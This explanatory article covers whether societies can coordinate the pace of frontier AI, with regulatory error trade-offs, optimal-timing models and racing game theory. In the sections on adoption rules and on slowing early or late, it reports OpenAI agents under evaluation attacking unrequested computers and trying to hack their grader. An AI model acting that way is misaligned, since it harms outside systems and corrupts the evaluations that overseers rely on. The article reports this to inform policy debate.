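# Can societies coordinate on the pace of AI, and do they regulate too little or too much?

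## What it means to coordinate on the pace of a technology

Most technologies advance at whatever speed results from the separate decisions of the people who fund, build and regulate them. Coordinating on pace means choosing that speed together. People can coordinate to speed a technology up, as governments have done by pooling money to get vaccines sooner, or to slow it down, as biologists did in the 1970s when they organised a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA. In artificial intelligence (AI), the debate over pace is mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these systems.

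The question became practical in 2026, when the heads of AI companies asked for a slower pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for one. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

### Speed, adoption and direction

Pace here means the rate at which frontier AI systems improve, as distinct from adoption, the rate at which people and organisations put existing systems to use. A medical regulator that forbids hospitals to rely on AI diagnoses slows adoption without slowing improvement at the frontier. A limit on training new models would slow that improvement, but adoption could keep rising for years because firms take a long time to reorganise their work around a tool they already have.

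Rules on adoption come too late for some dangers. One main reason *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives for slowing down is an episode in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The agents were being evaluated at the time, so a rule about how customers use AI would not have covered them.

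The direction of a technology is what its builders work on. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, counts moving people and funding from very large models to less risky projects as one form of slowing dangerous AI. This need not reduce total effort, so someone who dislikes slowdowns can support it. But some choices of direction also determine speed. The clearest case is automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It may speed up everything else a company does, which is why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes speed limits specifically on "full recursive self-improvement", the point at which this process runs by itself.

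### Regulating too little and regulating too much

Under-regulation means rules so weak or late that people suffer harms greater than the burden of preventing them. Over-regulation means rules under which the benefits lost or delayed outweigh the harms prevented. An accident therefore does not prove under-regulation, since preventing it may have been too burdensome, and a burdensome rule may still be justified by the harm it prevents. A government can also do both at once, by regulating a harmless product heavily and a dangerous one not at all.

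Some of these costs are harder to see than others. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report on hazards such as asbestos, says that preventive action has tangible, short-term costs that fall on identifiable people, while the costs of inaction are vaguer, more scattered and slower to arrive. On its own, this would suggest that societies regulate too little, but the benefits lost when a technology is held back can be just as hard to see. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody can identify the patients whom an untested vaccine would have saved. Soft Machines' *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, an essay on science policy, argues that failing to innovate can also be irresponsible.

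Many of these losses happen because someone mistook a dangerous thing for a safe one, or a safe thing for a dangerous one. Statisticians call these mistakes false negatives and false positives, but "missed hazard" and "false alarm" are easier to keep apart.

| | Restricted | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Correct restriction: X-ray machines in shoe shops, once US states had banned them | Missed hazard: the same machines in the three decades after the mid-1920s |
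| **Safe** | False alarm: saccharin, which had to carry a label in the US from 1977 because officials thought it caused cancer | Correct permission: the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, which health agencies went on recommending through the autism scare |

The shoe-shop fluoroscope was an X-ray cabinet that let customers see the bones of their feet inside a new shoe. Millions of children and adults used one, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's Looking at You, Kids*. The Wisconsin Historical Society notes that by the 1920s many X-ray pioneers had died painful and well-publicised deaths, and that the first tentative guidelines on exposure came out before anyone had patented the machine. Yet the number of states with a ban did not reach 33 until 1970, according to Lawrence (2008). This was also an easy case, because the machines mostly helped to sell expensive shoes and the public lost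 almost nothing when they were banned, whereas the public could lose a great deal from a restriction on frontier AI.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and confirmed only four as false alarms, including saccharin. In about a third of the 88 the danger was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But four is better read as a minimum, because a case counted only if a regulator had acted and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. This test excludes unsettled cases. It also excludes ruinously expensive rules against small but real risks, which would be over-regulation by the definition above.

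Regulators that miss fewer hazards usually ban more safe products by mistake. Suppose a regulator uses an imperfect laboratory test to screen 100 new chemicals, 10 of which are dangerous. If it bans only the chemicals with alarming results, it might catch 6 dangerous ones and ban 5 safe ones. If it also bans those with doubtful results, it might catch 9 but ban 20 safe ones. To catch 9 while banning no more than 5 safe ones, it would need a more accurate test. *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), a review of work by the philosopher Carl Cranor, describes this trade-off for chemicals suspected of causing cancer, where requiring less proof of harm keeps more harmful chemicals off the market but also more useful ones.

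Where better information is not to be had, the regulator must weigh one mistake against the other. A National Academies report credits Talbot Page with the case, made in 1978, for balancing the social costs of both kinds of error, which works better than trying only to avoid one of them. In symbols, let *p* be the probability that the thing is dangerous, *M* the cost of a missed hazard and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Restriction is then worthwhile when

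*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If a missed hazard would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should restrict anything with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. This policy would still be right even if most of what it restricts turned out to be safe.

For AI, both the probability of harm and the damage it would do are guesses. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on the analysis of AI risk, considers a regulator who dramatically overestimates one or the other and so delays a useful technology. A regulator who underestimates them makes the opposite error and delays too little. The National Academies report adds that real decisions are seldom binary, since substances vary in potency and limits vary in strictness. The pace of AI is also a matter of degree, so a society can get it slightly wrong.

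### The Collingridge dilemma

Better information about a technology tends to arrive late. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described the resulting problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people could still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. In his words, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The technology becomes entrenched as jobs, buildings and habits grow up around it. A town laid out for cars, for example, is expensive to rebuild for trams.

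Collingridge thought some control was possible. He advised societies to prefer decisions they could easily reverse, which in practice meant choosing small units over giant ones, keeping fixed costs low, and keeping more than one design available. He also wanted mistakes to be discovered quickly. He saw competition as one obstacle, because rivals who are all perfecting the same design stop looking for alternatives.

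Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from this bind. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, recounts critics' argument that the threat is neither imminent nor likely, so regulators should wait until they know more before making rules for it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues against waiting. When an AI system connected to critical infrastructure fails, the damage can spread to other systems and multiply, whereas adding an extra safeguard as soon as early tests look bad often costs a roughly fixed amount. That argument is persuasive for failures that spread, but less so for a rule that would hold back a widely useful system, because acting early would delay large benefits.

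*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they do it. Not knowing enough can be a fair reason to postpone banning a use of AI, but it is a poor reason to postpone requiring developers to test their systems and report accidents, because regulators learn from those reports.

Amodei's case for acting in 2026 amounts to a claim that people now know enough about AI to act and are still able to. People have proposed a pause since at least 2023, but he thinks it made little sense then, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of strong ones. He writes that researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He may be right, but waiting also made AI harder to control, which is the problem Collingridge described. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models could barely produce one working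 line of code four years earlier, and that by 2026 they wrote most of the software at the leading AI firms. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of a $30 trillion market. That gave the company more to lose from a slowdown than it had in 2023.

### Collective action problems

Even people who agree on the right pace may fail to keep to it because of a collective action problem, in which each person does what is best for themselves given what the others are doing, and all of them end up worse off than if they had acted together. For example, when one spectator at a football match stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, no one sees better than before, and anyone who sits down alone sees nothing.

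*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, observes that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but does not call for an immediate one. Such tools could give each company or country some assurance that the others would slow down too.

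The same problem can make a technology develop too slowly. If every firm would benefit from a piece of basic research, each has a reason to let another firm pay for it, and the research may never get done. In that case, coordination can speed up development.

Grace warns against assuming that all coordination is this hard. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, with no treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. Other behaviour is rare because of stigma. These cases differ from the "prisoner's dilemma" that people often picture, in which every party gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. If AI developers came to believe that a certain system would probably destroy its owner along with everyone else, leaving it unbuilt would look more like the sand case. But unlike sand, such a system could still be tempting. A developer who expects enormous profits and puts the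 chance of disaster at a few per cent may well go ahead, and a rival with a lower estimate certainly will. Coordination therefore depends a good deal on whether the parties agree about the danger, whether or not they trust each other.

### Pacing, a pause and a ban

People who want AI to go slower want different things. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement without stopping it. Amodei writes that companies would continue training and technical progress but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Altman, quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (2026), says progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

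A pause halts improvement in capability, either for a limited time or until an exit condition, a test fixed in advance, is met. A permanent ban has no exit condition. Suppose companies would need one year to make a certain advance. Pacing might stretch that to two years, with work continuing throughout. A six-month pause would stop the work and then let it resume at its old speed. Under a ban, companies could never lawfully make the advance. US senator Bernie Sanders has called for both of the stronger measures, a pause and a law against the most advanced AI.

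Pacing, pauses and bans overlap in practice. If companies may proceed only with evaluators' approval, pacing becomes a pause when the evaluators withhold it. If nobody knows how to meet the conditions for ending the pause, it is effectively a ban. Amodei, who calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", is therefore relying on evaluators usually finding the models safe enough to continue.

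### Two opposite fears

Many people doubt that anyone can slow AI. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, a reluctant US government and geopolitics as the obstacles. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought the task could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. On the day Amodei's essay came out, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, spread the argument that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up.

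Grace counters with a list of valuable technologies that have advanced far more slowly than they could have, for reasons of safety or ethics. The most telling example is human cloning, which many countries have not pursued even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Some technologies were delayed without anyone restraining them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. But few of these examples involve anything close to the money and military interest that AI now attracts.

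Other people fear that a slowdown in AI would become permanent. They can point to American nuclear power, where critics of regulation describe a de facto moratorium on new plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that utilities were deferring and cancelling reactors years before the accident, largely because of cost.

These fears rest on opposite estimates of how well governments can resist the incentives to build AI. If the incentives are too strong for any government to resist, a slowdown will not last long enough to become permanent. Both fears could come true only in different places, with cautious countries stopping for good and a less cautious one carrying on. Amodei's proposal tries to prevent that outcome by tying the length of any slowdown among democracies to the lead that American companies hold over China. He writes that Chinese projects will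 pull ahead if the slowdown exceeds that lead.

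## How fast is right? Models that weigh delay against danger

The size of their lead over China limits how long American companies can slow down without falling behind. But judging whether a rule is too strict or too lax also requires a view on how long a slowdown would be worthwhile. Several philosophers and economists have built small mathematical models to work this out. The models all weigh the danger of going ahead against what people lose by waiting, and their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about what that loss is.

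### Launching now or never

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher best known for writing about human extinction, surprised many readers by arguing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) that even a high risk of extinction could be worth taking. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, would cure ageing if all went well. He compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He asks what would be best for people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and leaves out anyone who might be born later.

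People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that a launch kills everybody at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

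The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33%. The calculation also compares launching today with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. Launching later might be better than either option if the delay made the launch safer.

### How long to wait

Suppose the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe starts at *P*₀ and falls as safety research proceeds, so that after *t* years it is *P*₀·exp(−*s*·*t*). The number *s* is the speed of safety progress. Meanwhile there is a constant hazard *m*, the chance per year that something else stops people from ever reaching the launch. If all that counts is reaching a safe launch, the chance of success is

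exp(−*m*·*t*) × (1 − *P*₀·exp(−*s*·*t*)).

The part before the multiplication sign is the chance of lasting until year *t*, and the part in brackets is the chance that the launch then goes well.

Take *P*₀ = 20%, *s* = 0.5 a year and *m* = 1% a year. An immediate launch succeeds 80% of the time. At that point, waiting lowers the launch risk at a rate of *s* × *P*, or 10 percentage points a year, while the background hazard costs *m* × (1 − *P*), or 0.8 points a year. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. But safety research removes a fixed share of a shrinking risk, so each further year gains less than the one before. Waiting should stop when the gain and the cost are equal:

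*s* × *P* = *m* × (1 − *P*), which gives *P* = *m*/(*m* + *s*).

Here that is 0.01/0.51, or about 2%. The risk falls from 20% to that level in ln(10.2)/0.5, or about 4.6 years, when the chance of success is about 94%. Waiting ten years would lower that chance to 90%, because there would be little launch risk left to remove while the other hazard kept accumulating. Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) has the same stopping rule, which Bostrom summarises as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

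The best wait depends heavily on *s* and *m*. This table shows it for an initial risk of 20%, with the risk of launching after that wait in brackets.

| Speed of safety progress | *m* = 0.01% a year | *m* = 1% a year | *m* = 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.1 (risk falls about 10% a year) | 53 years (0.1%) | 7.9 years (9%) | no wait (20%) |
| *s* = 0.5 (about 39% a year) | 13.8 years (0.02%) | 4.6 years (2%) | 2.9 years (5%) |
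| *s* = 2 (about 86% a year) | 4.1 years (0.005%) | 1.8 years (0.5%) | 1.4 years (1.2%) |

Fast safety progress shortens the best wait because the safety work is finished sooner, but very slow progress can shorten it too, because waiting then reduces the danger very little. With *m* at 1%, the best wait falls to zero once *s* drops to 0.04.

The meaning of *m* depends on what one cares about. For a person who hopes to benefit from superintelligence, it is the yearly chance of dying before it arrives, which averages about 2.5%. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, *m* is the much smaller yearly chance that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster wipes humanity out. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes the second view and concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with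 all the others.

Bostrom's timing model uses the 2.5% figure and counts expected years of life. If the initial risk is 20%, the best wait is eight months when safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and 2.6 years when it removes half. The best wait exceeds a decade only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses fairly slowly.

These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as one now. Many economists discount the future, counting later benefits for less. A discount rate of 3% a year shrinks the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the loss from dying soon, so it favours caution. The eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With a 50% initial risk and safety progress of only 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after a successful launch would be twice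 as good as life now, discounting favours launching sooner, and the best plan in both of these cases is to launch immediately. The model is therefore a weak guide to policy, because its answer can change from 29 years to zero depending on how good we assume future life will be.

### Slowing down early or late

Safety research may go faster once a superintelligent system exists, because researchers could then experiment on it and use it to help with the work, whereas now they have to guess what such systems will be like. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five years of research beforehand cut the risk by 23% in total, and the first 16 months with a finished system cut it by 48%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan in that scenario would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then hold the finished system back for those 16 months. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor,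 slow to berth". Amodei makes the same point less formally in claiming that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

Bostrom assumes the size of that late burst of progress. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds a weaker case for waiting. Gan models the period between AI that can automate all of software engineering and AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. A 12-month pause at the very start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety research, cuts the risk to 15%. Starting the pause later is better only if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and much of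 the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, the gain can be small. In a version where productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is the tenth month, and waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%.

One reason for the difference is that Bostrom's model assumes AI can do no harm before launch. In Gan's, a powerful system is dangerous whenever it is running, so a year-long pause late in development means a year of exposure to that danger. The evidence favours Gan on this point, because OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers while the company was still evaluating them. If a system can do harm before its release, developers should slow down before they have built it.

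Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. Work could move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes under a national security exemption. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that current leads are only a few months.

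Another of his worries is an overhang, in which chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause and progress then jumps when it ends. In Gan's model, this need not add to the danger. An early 12-month pause would lower the risk by about five points even if the lab learned nothing about safety during it, because the lab would then have more computing power and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This holds only if the danger of each advance does not depend on its speed. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about an overhang believe, the pause could raise the risk instead.

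### Growth, irreversible harm and learning

Bostrom weighs the risk against extra years of life, while the economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs it mainly against extra income. In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but brings a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner chooses how many years to run it. The best number of years depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

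A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people start out valuing a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk until that multiple reaches ten. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the multiple reaches ten after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With the same technology, but with each doubling adding only half as much as the one before, it does so after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk has been about 4%.

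Bostrom reports that the planner in Jones's model accepts far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. An extra year of life remains valuable even to people who already have everything they want to buy. So two people who agree about the danger may disagree about pace if one expects AI mostly to make goods cheaper and the other expects it to cure diseases.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a society that does not yet know whether a new technology is harmful. The society learns over time, but some of the damage may be irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be slow at first and speed up later if no harm appears.

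The case for delay is stronger when damage is irreversible. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 1 a year for 20 years, but has a 10% chance of bringing no benefits and doing permanent damage worth 100. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, so a regulator who can only allow or ban it should allow it. But if a year's wait would reveal whether it is dangerous, waiting and adopting only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 19 = 17.1. If people could instead undo the damage after a year, limiting the total loss to 5, adopting now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, slightly more than waiting.

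The example assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting. But some side effects appear only when many people use a technology, and then a cautious society may learn very little. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by waiting and by doing. It also assumes that the firm may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the rest of society. The rule that performs best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up in each period, which the regulator raises faster or more slowly as evidence comes in. Of the rules with that worst-case guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Bostrom reaches a similar view with a different model. When he adds safety tests, the best plan no longer has a fixed launch date, and the launch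 comes sooner if the tests go well.

This is a strong argument for rules that can change, but it does not establish the right pace. To set the limit, the regulator still needs its own estimate of the danger and the benefits.

### Numbers nobody has measured

The speed of safety progress is among the most important inputs in nearly all the models of extinction risk. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so he asks what a regulator could promise without knowing this. Suppose the regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly risk never exceeds a ceiling, and that no advance arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

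In his scenario, the final model without protection would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take an estimated 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of 18 for development and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

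At 69%, one plan does work. The lab spends a year only on safety research, then develops its models on the original schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the lab can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for more safety work. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have had from AI over five years, and they have no service at all for the first two and a half.

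Slowing AI development can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that slows development by a year by reserving most computing power for customers and safety work. In that case, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because people spend longer living with dangerous models. A regulator who knows nothing about how productive safety research is therefore cannot be sure that slowing down helps.

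The models' precise results rest on guesses, as Gan acknowledges. The models are more useful for finding out which guesses matter. For example, a safety test that measures how fast the danger is falling may be worth more than one that measures today's danger more precisely.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. He mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, after writing for years about the enormous number who could live in the future. A surgical patient risks only one life, whereas a failed launch would also prevent every later generation from existing.

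A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that Bostrom's simple calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for centuries. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but the 97% risk of extinction is worse for anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues, because the 3% who survive could have descendants. Bostrom replied that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk was acceptable, and that his later models include more of what matters.

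The same reader also reran the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly safety progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and the launch risk fell from about 19% to 6%. These people would still have about 1,000 expected years of life. This result most damages Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be short, because it assumes only mild concern for the future.

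Bostrom says he would not endorse the focus on existing people as a complete moral view, but he thinks it could be part of a better one and that its implications are worth working out separately. He also observes that governments give very little weight to people in future millennia. That is true, but governments that neglect the distant future might still object to ending it. His defence justifies the paper as an exercise, but it does not justify the surgery comparison, which he makes without that qualification.

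Häggström also doubts that the models capture what living people want. He expects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence for this, and people with a fatal illness might well answer differently. But he is right that Bostrom's calculations mainly count people's own future years of life, when many people also want their grandchildren to have a world to live in.

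Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks that unanimous agreement would be too much to ask, but that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from another reader by saying that people can analyse the consequences of a choice regardless of who ought to make it. The two positions are compatible. Voters can use a model's results to help them decide, but a company cannot treat those results as permission to risk the lives of people who voted no.

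### Disagreements about facts and about values

Judging rules on AI depends heavily on how dangerous a launch would be, a factual question that nobody can answer yet. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who puts the initial risk at 1% should want to launch immediately unless safety progress is extraordinarily fast, and will regard almost any compulsory delay as over-regulation. Someone who puts it at 50% and expects safety research to remove a tenth of the risk each year should want to wait more than nine years. Other relevant factual questions are whether safety research works better on stronger models, how much harm a system can do before its launch, and how likely other disasters are.

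Even when all the facts are known, reasonable people will disagree about how much future generations count, how heavily to discount the future, whose consent a launch requires, and how much priority to give the old, the sick and the poor. On Bostrom's analysis, those three groups have the most to gain from an early launch.

How much the moral disagreement matters, however, depends on how fast safety progresses. If progress is fast, as in the bottom row of the table, a person who cares only about those now alive would wait 1.4 years and a person who cares only about humanity's survival would wait 4.1 years, so they could probably compromise. In the top row, one would launch today and the other would wait 53 years.

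## Why rivals speed up when all of them would rather slow down

Two developers could agree on how long it would be best to wait and still both launch early. Each has to guess what the other will do, and that guess can lead a developer to speed up even if it would prefer that everyone slow down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this happens.

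### Two similar games

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to race or to pace, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B slows down, developer A does better by racing (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If B races, A still does better by racing (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises to slow down do not solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise.

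A lone racer gets the payoff of 4 only if it survives. If racing endangers the racer too, winning alone is worth less, perhaps 2.5.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now a developer that expects its rival to slow down wants to slow down too, and one that expects its rival to race still wants to race. It is therefore stable for both to slow down and also for both to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

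Pacing takes considerable trust. If A believes B will pace with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) from pacing and 2.5*q* + 2 × (1 − *q*) from racing, so pacing is better only if *q* is above two thirds. If two developers are each 60% sure that the other will pace, both will race, even though neither wants to cheat.

### Which game AI developers are playing

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the AI companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. But that is true in both tables, where such a lab gets only 1. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it were confident that its rivals had slowed down.

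Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, argues that AI may well be a stag hunt. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of human extinction and otherwise shapes the world order. If its competitor builds it first, the risk is 60% and the competitor shapes the world order. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10% and the resulting order is somewhere between the two. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the competitor is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may outweigh the advantage of a better place in the world if humanity survives.

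Whether a country prefers mutual restraint to rushing alone depends on how bad it thinks a world run by its competitor would be. If extinction counts as 0, the country's own victory as 1 and the competitor's victory as *v*, a shared outcome halfway between the two victories is worth (1 + *v*)/2. With Carlsmith's risks, rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so restraint is better if *v* is more than about 0.11. The game is therefore a stag hunt unless each side thinks the other's victory is nearly as bad as extinction, which would make it a prisoner's dilemma again.

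Carlsmith adds that the game could be better still, because if a second racer adds danger, going slowly may be the best choice whatever the competitor does. In the second table, the payoff from mutual racing would then be below 1. The game could also be worse than in either table, because a developer that does not believe in the danger will race regardless and see no reason to sign an agreement. This seems the most serious difficulty with the stag hunt view, since estimates of the danger differ widely.

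*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a huge disaster may not hold racers back. If the disaster would hit everyone no matter who caused it, it is as bad when a rival moves first as when you do, so it gives you no reason to let the rival go first. This holds if the rival will build the system anyway, but not if the rival would have waited, because then the disaster could be avoided if both sides waited. Whether the risk deters racing therefore depends largely on what each side expects the other to do, and Carlsmith warns that such expectations can be self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

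*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries. Both benefit if both hold back, but each would still gain by advancing in secret. This is a prisoner's dilemma until monitoring is good enough to remove the gain from cheating. Even then, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the countries would still have to trust each other enough to begin a pause.

### Skill, corner-cutting and knowledge of rivals

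In the tables, each developer has only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can choose any safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster for everyone.

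A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a slightly greater risk of disaster, which the team brings about only if it wins, so it counts for 1/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

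*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team's carelessness is less likely to matter. More enmity does too, because losing is then worse. A larger *μ* makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

The table shows the surprising effect of information on the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2. At this value, the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

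| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety. But if teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is fairly unlikely, because every team would have to be weak. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous whenever the two best teams are close. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can set its safety level no higher than 0.3 without letting the runner-up win by cutting corners. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster, however capable the two teams are.

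But public information can be safer than private information. With *μ* = 1 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster for two teams is 42% with public information and 56% with private information. More teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. With *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five, because the most skilled of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble.

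In this model the team with the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A country whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety raises the chance of winning by more.

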